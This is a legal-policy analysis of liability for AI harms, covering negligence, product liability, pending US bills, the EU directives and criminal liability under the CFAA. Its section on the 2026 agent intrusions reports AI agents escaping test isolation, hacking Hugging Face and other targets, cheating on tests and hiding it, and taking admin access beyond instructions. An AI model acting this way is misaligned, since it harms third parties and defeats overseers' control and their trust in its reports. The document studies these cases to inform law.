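California's basic negligence rule makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause by a "want of ordinary care or skill", according to a California State Assembly committee's bill analysis. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of ordinary care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under his formula, a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability (P) of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm (L), or B < P × L.

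Suppose another week of checks on the barrier in the hospital case would cost $200,000, and an escape would cause $20 million of harm. If the checks would cut the chance of an escape from 5 percent to 1 percent, they would prevent $800,000 of expected harm, so skipping them is careless. If the checks would only cut the chance from 1.5 percent to 1 percent, they would prevent $100,000 of expected harm. The developer can then reasonably skip them, and if the agent escapes, the patients recover nothing.

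A developer that runs every worthwhile check still leaves a 1 percent chance of an escape in each test, and under negligence law strangers bear that risk. Over a hundred equally careful tests, the chance of at least one escape is about 63 percent. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the danger agents pose to third parties. This remaining risk is the main reason some lawyers want strict liability.

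Juries rarely get such exact numbers, and they usually compare the defendant with others in its industry. Frontier developers have few settled practices to compare. Ryan Calo told Axios that this makes negligence harder to prove, though he thinks the law can still push companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. But a company can be negligent even if its whole industry is lax. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not having radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though many other tugs had none.

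The patients would also need evidence from inside the company, although they might not have to explain how the model works. Anat Lior, the Drexel law professor who criticized SB 3444, gave Axios the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light, where a court could infer fault from the event alone. Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a similar "malfunction doctrine" for foundation models. Under it, a plaintiff could reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort. The hospital break-in would easily qualify, but courts have not yet adopted the doctrine for negligence claims.

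### Whether a model is a product

If a court treats software as a product, a plaintiff can use product liability law to argue that its design was defective. In many states, she must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a version that ends a conversation when a child describes a suicide plan. Other courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

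The leading ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after months of conversations with the app's chatbots. The company argued that its software was not a product and that the First Amendment protected it from claims over harmful speech.

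Judge Anne Conway rejected both arguments at that stage, in May 2025. She let claims for defective design, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices go ahead, and dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to the website AI Standard of Care. Her ruling distinguished design from expression. An app's failure to check its users' ages is a design problem and a character's words are closer to expression, but lawyers can expect to argue over the many features in between.

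Garcia had also sued Google, and Conway let claims against it continue, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the product. That theory could matter to any frontier developer whose model runs inside another company's app.

The case never reached a jury because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it, along with suits by families in other states, on terms they did not disclose. The ruling therefore remains one trial judge's view, reached before either side had proved its facts, and judges elsewhere do not have to follow it.

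### Harm that passes through the user

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months and helped him plan his death. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices. Many similar suits followed, and Axios counted a dozen against OpenAI in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to wrongful death, mental distress or a "dangerous public nuisance".

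In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had misused the product, that he had been at risk before he began using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also cited its terms of use, under which minors needed a parent's consent to use ChatGPT and users were not to rely on its output as their only source of truth. OpenAI also invoked Section 230, although Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that the company was not claiming protection under that statute.

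Causation is the hardest part of such cases. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death, though they make exceptions, for instance if the defendant had a duty to prevent it. Misuse is a weaker defense than it sounds, because manufacturers generally have to design for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that teenagers will ignore an age rule. The hundred referrals could help either side, since they are evidence that the safeguards worked but also that the system had detected the danger and kept the conversation going.

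California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. According to the website Humanoid Liability, they can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame the plaintiff. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) disputes the claim that AI's unpredictability defeats causation. Its position seems right for the hospital case, for the reason Judge Calabresi gave in *Zuchowicz*.

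In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that users can check for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The ruling concerned false information rather than physical injury, and it does not bind American judges, but OpenAI makes a fairly similar argument when it relies on its terms of use.

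### Strangers who signed no contract

The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman from Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Adams herself was not the one using ChatGPT.

The lack of a contract doesn't defeat a claim like hers. American courts began dropping the requirement of a contract for dangerous products after *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), in which a driver recovered from a carmaker although he had bought the car from a dealer. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court extended strict product liability to bystanders. A stranger is better off than a customer in one respect, because she has not agreed to arbitration or a limit on damages.

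Strangers are much less likely to recover damages if nobody suffers physical injury. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else. The person who lost the place would find it hard to sue anyone under American law, because the user never asked for a hack, the developer may have been careful, and the harm is purely economic. Gabriel Weil warned of this gap in an interview with Bloomberg, saying that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

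Ramakrishnan would close part of the gap by widening the duty of care. Developers would owe compensation for economic or emotional injury if a model behaved much like a serious human wrongdoer. The hospital could then seek the week's income it lost.

### The suit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

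California's Unfair Competition Law allows private plaintiffs to get an injunction and recover money a defendant took from them, but not damages. If the nonprofits won, the companies would have to stop the challenged conduct, but people whom AI had already injured would receive nothing from the judgment.

The nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property themselves. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this test if it had to divert staff time to respond to the practice it challenges. It will be harder for the nonprofits to prove that the companies' business practices were unfair or unlawful. The leaders' warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of a danger, but that knowledge is not enough by itself. California judges can also decline to issue an injunction that would draw them into complex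 economic policy, and they may well do so if asked to halt an industry. A court could much more easily write and supervise an order to fix a particular barrier. The suit was three weeks old in early December, so the companies had barely begun to defend it.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, but it has not become law. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim for the harm they cause. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a toy car, saying that parents can sue its maker if it breaks and injures a child.

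**Fault.** The bill provides four grounds for liability, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective condition that is unreasonably dangerous. The first two require proof of carelessness. A plaintiff challenging a design could point to a reasonable alternative or, in some cases, argue that the design was "manifestly unreasonable" without proposing an alternative. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces parts of the bill to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, so the bill does not simply reflect what trial lawyers want. The bill would treat violations of safety law as defects and sometimes let a jury infer a defect from the incident, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

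The US Attorney General, a state attorney general, an individual or a class of individuals could sue under the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, according to the sponsors' section-by-section summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. The hospital is none of these, so it might depend on an attorney general to sue. Plaintiffs would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The act would also apply to harm that happened before it passed, as long as the suit began afterward. This could help families like the Raines if they had not yet sued.

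**Developer and deployer.** A deployer is anyone who uses or operates a system. It would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Suppose the hospital agent had been working for a travel company when it broke in, and the company had neither substantially modified nor intentionally misused it. If the patients had sued a solvent developer within the court's jurisdiction, the judge would dismiss the travel company from the case. If the developer was bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction, the travel company could have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money. A small business that buys an agent from an obscure foreign laboratory would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

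Contract terms that waive rights, restrict where a person can sue or unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, whether the contract is between a developer and a deployer or between either of them and a consumer.

The bill might also cover the original hospital case, even though nobody sold the agent, because its definition of a developer includes a company that builds a system for its own commercial use. The developer could reply that strict liability applies to defects present at deployment, and that an agent in testing had not been deployed. The patients would answer that the company was using the agent and was therefore a deployer. According to the summary, both main liability sections cover harm to a "business or consumer", so the patients' lawyers would also want to check that the definitions include bystanders.

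Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, has similar terms. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) lists physical injury, property damage, financial harm, reputational injury and psychological anguish among the losses the draft covers. The hospital's lost income would count, and some of the losses in Weil's gap might too. The draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, which would remove one of OpenAI's arguments against the Raines.

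### The CLAIM Act and SAFE AI Act drafts

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would help third parties sue developers over harm from their AI agents. The July version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act gave third parties no such claim.

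Stanciuc writes that a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. This goes further than the two negligence routes in the AI LEAD Act. In the example with the formula, the patients could recover damages even if no worthwhile check would have prevented the escape. They would still have to prove that the agent caused their injuries.

A clause against waivers matters less in a bill for third parties, since most of them have signed nothing. But the contract between the developer and its business customer can still affect who pays. If the travel company had promised to cover the developer's legal costs, the patients could win against the developer and the travel company would end up paying. An assessment of the draft should check whether it addresses such promises and whether its definitions make clear if an agent in testing counts.

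The SAFE AI Act, the House discussion draft that would let officials block a release, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, Hashim and colleagues reported in December. The break-in closely fits that description. Because the rule covers unintended actions, the patients would not have to show that someone at the company wanted the harm, but it is unclear whether a careful developer would have a defense. How much the patients gained would depend on the draft's text about developers' care, who may sue, deployers and waivers. Most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after enactment, and neither the draft nor the CLAIM Act had become law by early December 2026.

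A different bill, from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. This standard is closer to negligence, because a developer could defend itself by showing that its limits were reasonable.

States are trying several approaches too. New York's Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act would make developers of very large models strictly liable for injuries to people who weren't using the models, according to BillTrack50, which listed the bill as in committee in January 2026. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes some state bills that would make developers and deployers jointly liable and others that would offer a safe harbor to companies that follow a recognized risk-management framework. California's SB 243 already lets people sue over violations of its rules on companion chatbots.

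### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a template that any state legislature could adopt. It would classify frontier models as products, even if customers reached them only as an online service. It defines a frontier model as one that works across at least two domains of human thinking and could cause death or other serious harm without meaningful human control. A developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

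The bill would keep each state's existing tests for a defect and add factors for courts to consider. One is whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, so a shutdown button that nobody could reach before the damage was done would not protect the developer from liability. Courts would also consider how the developer secured the model, what it tested before release, and how independent the testers were.

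The bill does not list who may sue, so that would depend on the state's product liability law. The original hospital patients may still be unable to recover damages, because the bill does not expressly remove the usual requirement that somebody sold or distributed the product. A legislature worried about accidents in testing would need to add a sentence removing that requirement.

The bill's rules on evidence are more favorable to plaintiffs. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years after a release. If a developer could not produce the relevant records, the court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case.

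Developers, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable for harm their acts had helped to cause, so a plaintiff could collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose the patients in the travel company example win $10 million, and the court assigns 80 percent of the responsibility to the developer. The patients could collect all $10 million from the developer, which would then have to pursue the travel company for $2 million. If the travel company was bankrupt, the developer would bear that $2 million loss. The developer could avoid liability only by proving that another company had altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) would not count as such an alteration.

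The bill would void waivers in user agreements and any contract clause that makes a distributor or deployer cover the developer's liability. In an accompanying summary, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that developers routinely use business contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that cannot test or fix the model. Under the bill, complying with regulations or industry standards would not by itself defeat a claim.

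The institute has also drafted a stricter bill, which treats frontier development as an abnormally dangerous activity. Its findings state a rule of liability "without regard to fault, defect, or compliance with industry practice" (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Plaintiffs would not have to prove either carelessness or a defect. This bill is also much harder to pass, partly because legislators would have to put building a chatbot's underlying model in the same category as blasting with explosives.

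### The two European directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces a directive from 1985, expressly covers software, including AI systems. Each member state has to write it into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A model already on sale by then stays under the old rules unless its maker later changes it substantially.

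Under the directive, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning. Damage includes death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes.

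The directive helps claimants prove their case more than American law does. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, once the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a hospital could not use it to recover its own losses. The patients would also have difficulty using it, because a manufacturer has a defense if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and this agent was still in testing. If the travel company had been running the agent commercially in Europe, the patients' position would be much stronger. Companies that share responsibility are jointly and severally liable, and no contract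 can exclude an injured person's rights.

In September 2022 the European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault. If a claimant showed that a developer had breached a relevant duty, and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI system did, the court could have presumed that the breach caused what the system did. Judges could also have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for carelessness therefore still depend on the national law of each member state. This matters most to businesses and to people harmed by something that was never on the market.

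| Measure | What the plaintiff must prove about fault | Who may sue | Developer and deployer | Waivers by contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senate bill) | Carelessness, a broken warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Individuals, classes, US and state attorneys general | Deployer liable if it modified or misused the system, or if the developer cannot answer for the harm | Unenforceable |
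| CLAIM Act (House draft) | Not carelessness | Injured third parties | Developer liable; check the draft for deployers | Check the draft |
| SAFE AI Act (House draft) | Not intent; check whether care is a defense | Check the draft | Developer liable; check the draft for deployers | Check the draft |
| Future of Life Institute's product bill (template) | A defect, under state law and added factors | Whoever can sue under state product liability law | Joint and several | Void, as are promises to cover the developer's liability |
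| EU Product Liability Directive (applies from December 9, 2026) | A defect, which courts sometimes presume | Injured individuals | Joint and several among the companies responsible | Not allowed |

### The case for a statute

Calo predicts that judges are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers. This seems sound, since more than a billion people use AI and judges will probably see it as socially useful. Without strict liability, plaintiffs have to show that the maker was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

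An activity's usefulness is a reason for a judge to hesitate before imposing strict liability. It is a weaker reason for a legislature, which can let the activity continue and require those who carry it out to pay for the accidents it causes. In Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), Deven Desai argues that strict liability would move the risk from society to the companies seeking the revenue. The Future of Life Institute adds that plaintiffs cannot see the records of design and safety choices they need to prove their claims, because the laboratories hold them.

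Settlements are another argument for legislation. Judges develop tort law by deciding cases, and a company with enough money can settle the cases it expects to lose. Families may need the money and be right to accept it, but the next plaintiff still has no appellate ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Legislators could resolve that question immediately by passing a statute.

Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, argues against relying on tort law so soon. As Weil summarizes his position, norms for AI are still forming, and differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The point about norms is a good objection to negligence liability, since a jury has to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. It is a weaker objection to strict liability, which doesn't require that decision. Limiting a statute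 to the largest developers would address much of the concern about small ones.

Some plaintiffs' lawyers doubt that a new statute is essential. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product liability law can address much of the problem. He may be right about children harmed by consumer apps, especially if other judges follow *Garcia*. The case for legislation is much stronger for people harmed by an agent they never used, particularly if the developer was careful, the agent was never on sale or the loss was purely financial.

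### What the developers have said about these measures

The sponsors' list of organizations endorsing the AI LEAD Act includes one AI company, Bria AI, and no frontier developers, though a company missing from the list doesn't necessarily oppose the bill. Even Bria emphasized rules over lawsuits. Its chief AI strategy officer, Vered Horesh, said the bill's greatest value lay in "moving beyond punishment after the fact", by which she meant clear standards for responsible development.

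OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint has a single sentence on accountability for severe harms and does not commit the company to any of the four American proposals. The company's answer to the Raines' lawsuit is more specific, but defendants usually raise every argument available, so a legal defense is limited evidence of what law a company would accept. It would still be worth a legislator asking OpenAI whether it would support a bill that ruled out the Section 230 argument.

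Anthropic's June framework would preserve existing state claims without adding new ones, so it is compatible with the AI LEAD Act but is not an endorsement of it. Anthropic's support for Illinois's SB 3261 is better evidence that the company is willing to accept liability than anything in the framework, although that bill's liability provision concerned only harm to children.

Google's settlement in *Garcia* is weak evidence of its policy, since companies settle for many reasons. A legislator should ask Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI for their positions on the text of a particular bill, including whether each company would accept liability for an accident that reasonable care could not have prevented.

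## Checking whether a company or its executives could be prosecuted

A company can pay damages out of revenue and pass part of the cost to an insurer, but a criminal conviction can put people in prison. Prosecutors therefore have to prove more than injured people do in a negligence case, usually including mens rea (a guilty state of mind). Criminal liability was mostly theoretical for frontier developers until the summer of 2026, when several companies' agents got into other organizations' computers.

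### The 2026 agent intrusions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model in an isolated environment. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production database, according to City & State PA (2026). Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the scale of the attack to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, and that the attack was an offshoot of this larger effort.

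Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, writes that nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or any other frontier developer directed, asked or even suggested that agents hack anyone. Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face either. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI says it learned of it days later from Hugging Face.

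OpenAI disclosed the incident in July and published a technical report in late August. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September, accusing the company of withholding important details and giving outside investigators too little access. According to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026), OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed account.

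Anthropic described similar cases in which its models went beyond their instructions, and on August 6 Meta said that one of its models had reached the internet by itself and hacked another company, according to the Associated Press story *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (SHOOTonline, 2026). More cases involving OpenAI came out in the autumn. Its agents had taken data from Australian government websites and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own key systems, including the one that stores its passwords. Hawley has also named the US Commerce and Education Departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission as targets, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

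Some of the incidents people group with these were not break-ins. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the suit that Public Citizen and other nonprofits brought to stop frontier AI development, lists a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police and an agent that got past a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts. A hacking statute would not cover the police report, and whether it covers bypassing the paywall could depend on how the paywall worked.

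### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, element by element

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main federal hacking law. The offense that best fits the July attack is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and thereby obtaining information. A prosecutor would have to prove the following elements:

- **A person.** The statute's definition includes companies as well as individuals. An agent is neither, so the defendant would have to be OpenAI or somebody who worked there.
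- **Access.** The agents entered the database. People have long committed this crime by means of software, so the fact that a program did the work is not a defense in itself, but the prosecutor must still connect the access to the defendant.
- **Lack of authorization.** Hugging Face had not let the agents in.
- **A protected computer.** This covers any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means nearly anything connected to the internet.
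- **Information.** Reading data is enough, even if the intruder copies and sells nothing.
- **Intent.** The defendant must have accessed the computer intentionally, and here the case against OpenAI probably fails.

In 1986, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in this offense because it did not want to punish people who accidentally accessed someone else's files. The Justice Department tells prosecutors in its manual to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. OpenAI's staff did not know about the access until Hugging Face told them. Their ignorance is a strong defense to this charge, though it would look bad in a negligence suit.

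The CFAA also punishes damage to computers, which could include the overwritten appointments in the hospital case. One offense covers intentional damage. Others cover damage caused recklessly or even without fault, but only if the person intentionally accessed the computer without authorization.

*United States v. Morris* (1991) shows how harsh this can be. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he had planned and crashed computers across the country. An appeals court upheld his conviction because the government had to prove only that he intended the access, not the damage. But Morris had designed his program to enter computers he had no right to use. The hospital's developer gave its agent a target on a closed network and meant it to stay there, so *Morris* does not help the prosecutor.

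Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under the present statute. He said even an amendment might not help, because laws of this kind are supposed to be "technology neutral".

### If the agents had been employees

At the September 30 hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm asked senators to take any of the long reports on the July attack and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The agents' attempts to hide what they had done strengthen the comparison, since juries often treat concealment by a human as evidence of a guilty mind.

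The change in wording would also make it much easier to convict the company. A corporation has no mind, so American courts attribute its employees' crimes to it. The Supreme Court approved this in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), after the railroad's managers had paid illegal rebates to a customer. Under the federal rule, the employee must have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. A company can be convicted even if it forbade the conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld the chain's conviction for illegally pressuring a supplier, even though the purchasing agent responsible had acted against instructions.

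A human tester who hacked Hugging Face to get a better score for an OpenAI model could therefore make OpenAI guilty of a federal crime. If an AI agent did the same, it would have no criminal intent that the law recognizes, so there would be no intent to attribute to OpenAI. A court could try to treat the agent's goal as the company's intent, but that would be very bold in a criminal case, where judges are supposed to resolve real doubts about a statute in the defendant's favor.

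The gap will matter more as companies replace employees with agents, because each replacement removes a person whose guilty mind could make the company guilty. This is a good argument for changing the law, but it does not prove that OpenAI's staff committed a crime, since none of them chose to hack Hugging Face as Ohm's imaginary employee did.

Prosecutors can also show what a company knew by adding together what different employees knew. An appeals court let a jury do this in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). In the hospital case, if one engineer knew that the barrier was weak and another knew that the agent could exploit such a weakness, their combined knowledge would count as the company's knowledge of the danger. Courts have been much more reluctant to find intent this way when no single employee had it, and the CFAA requires intent.

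### Whether repeated incidents prove knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company this happened to could say it had not known its agents could act this way. Kajunju argued that after a second, third or fourth incident, no company can say that, so the next incident is at least "knowing".

OpenAI's record gives this argument some support. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But a company can know that escapes happen without knowing that a particular test will produce one. Suppose each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape, and a company runs 5,000 tests a year. The company can be more than 99 percent sure that at least one agent will escape during the year, and still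 be 99.9 percent sure that the agent it is about to test will not. Under criminal law, running that test would usually be reckless at most. Similarly, a builder who expects one fatal accident over ten years of construction has not knowingly killed the worker who dies.

Repeated incidents would therefore help a prosecutor a great deal under a statute that required recklessness or negligence, but only a little under the CFAA. Similar incidents would help more. If an agent had already used a flaw to get through a barrier, and the company reran the test without fixing the flaw, a jury might well conclude that the company's managers were practically certain the agent would do it again.

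California also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. Criminal law treats ignoring a sign very differently from missing one. A manager who reads an alert and closes it has knowledge. A manager who suspects that an agent is loose and orders the team not to check the logs may be willfully blind, which courts treat as equivalent to knowing. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court limited that doctrine to people who believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. A manager who never noticed the alert does not meet that test, even if missing it was careless.

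### When an executive can be convicted

A company's guilt does not make its chief executive guilty. Prosecutors normally have to show that the executive committed the crime, ordered it, knowingly helped with it or agreed to it in advance. If the hospital developer's chief executive had seen the agent inside the scheduling system and told the team to let it finish, that would probably be enough, but just approving the test budget would not be.

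Under some statutes, the responsible corporate officer doctrine applies, and an executive can be guilty of a violation they had the power to prevent but didn't, even if they took no part in it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in one of its warehouses. The trial court had fined him $250. The doctrine developed in cases about food and drug offenses that require no proof of intent, so prosecutors could not simply apply it to the CFAA. Congress would have to write a similar rule for AI.

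Carelessness can also lead to prison if a statute provides for it. Edward Hanousek supervised a railroad's rock-quarrying project in Alaska. While he was off duty, a backhoe operator struck an oil pipeline and polluted a river. Hanousek received a six-month prison sentence for negligently causing the spill, a misdemeanor under the Clean Water Act, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1999.

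In the hospital case, the patient's death might support a charge of involuntary manslaughter, which in California can rest on criminal negligence, a gross departure from ordinary care that shows disregard for human life. The utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter in 2020, after its poorly maintained equipment started the Camp Fire. It paid a fine of about $3.5 million, and prosecutors charged no individuals. If a manager at the developer had read an engineer's warning that the agent could get out, and had run the test that afternoon anyway, manslaughter would be a more promising charge than hacking. It would still be difficult to prove, because prosecutors would have to show that the manager recognized, or was grossly careless about, a danger to life and not just to computers.

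Executives can also be prosecuted for what they do after an incident. Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, had no part in the 2016 theft of its users' data, but a jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing the crime. If an executive at a frontier developer concealed from investigators that a model had escaped, the executive could be charged with obstruction even if no one had committed a crime in the escape itself. Objecting to a broad subpoena is lawful, however, and California's complaint that OpenAI "stonewalled" its inquiry is not an accusation of obstruction.

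### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around October 1, 2026. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the bill would amend the CFAA to make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. It had not become law by early December.

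葉 summarizes different tests for the two groups:

- An **operator** would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A **developer** would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking.

The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could prosecute anyone who committed, attempted or conspired to commit the CFAA's hacking offenses. Giving states this power is unusual, since normally only federal prosecutors can prosecute federal crimes. It could matter a great deal under an administration that prefers to let the AI industry regulate itself.

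The developer's test would remove most of the obstacle to prosecution in the July case. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills, so it knew they could hack. A prosecutor would then have to prove only that the safeguards were unreasonable, which is close to what an injured person proves in a negligence suit. The hospital's developer skipped a week of checks that would have found the flaw, so it could face prosecution even though none of its staff knew the agent had left the closed network.

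This seems broader than what Hawley described before introducing the bill. Roll Call reported that he planned to make companies liable for "reckless design" and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, whereas "should have known" also covers a developer that was unaware of it. An assessment of the bill depends on how its final text uses these terms and whether the lower standard can lead to prison or only to fines and damages. The CFAA's current maximum for a first offense of intentional damage is ten years in prison, which would be very severe for carelessness.

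Murphy said that executives whose companies' products cause damage could face jail. Whether they do will depend partly on who counts as a "developer". If the definition covers only the company that builds the agent, prosecutors will still need to prove that the executive took part. If it includes individuals who control the agent's design or safeguards, a chief safety officer might be at greater risk of prosecution than a chief executive who left those decisions to others.

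The CFAA already lets people who suffer certain kinds of damage or loss sue, but it bars claims for "the negligent design or manufacture" of software. Unless the bill changes or overrides that bar, a developer could argue that it defeats hacked organizations' new claim for missing safeguards.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. At the hearing, Hawley's fellow Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst emphasized competition with China. Hawley had invited OpenAI's Sam Altman, who did not attend. OpenAI said that it had received the invitation the previous Friday. It also said that it looked forward to working on federal legislation "that materially raises the safety bar", a description that would fit a testing law at least as well as a criminal one.

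### The GUARD Act and the proposed ban on superintelligence

The GUARD Act, which Hawley introduced in October 2025, would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit minors to harm themselves or others, according to Sun Times News' *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to protect kids from AI Chatbots passes committee*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously, and the reported version, US Senate's *S. 3062* (2025), is on the Senate's calendar.

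As introduced, the bill set a fine of up to $100,000 per offense for anyone who offered such a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard" of the risk. A prosecutor might be able to meet that standard by showing that the company found in internal tests that its chatbot encouraged children's suicide, then released it without fixing the problem. The prosecutor would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted the chatbot to do this. Committees often amend such details, so readers should check the reported text.

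The bill included criminal offenses. Roll Call's *Senators unveil bipartisan chatbot child safety bill* reported that it gave families no new right to sue, and that its sponsors presented the lack of one as a reason for technology companies to accept the bill. Character.AI said it was reviewing the details. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, objected to the age checks on First Amendment grounds.

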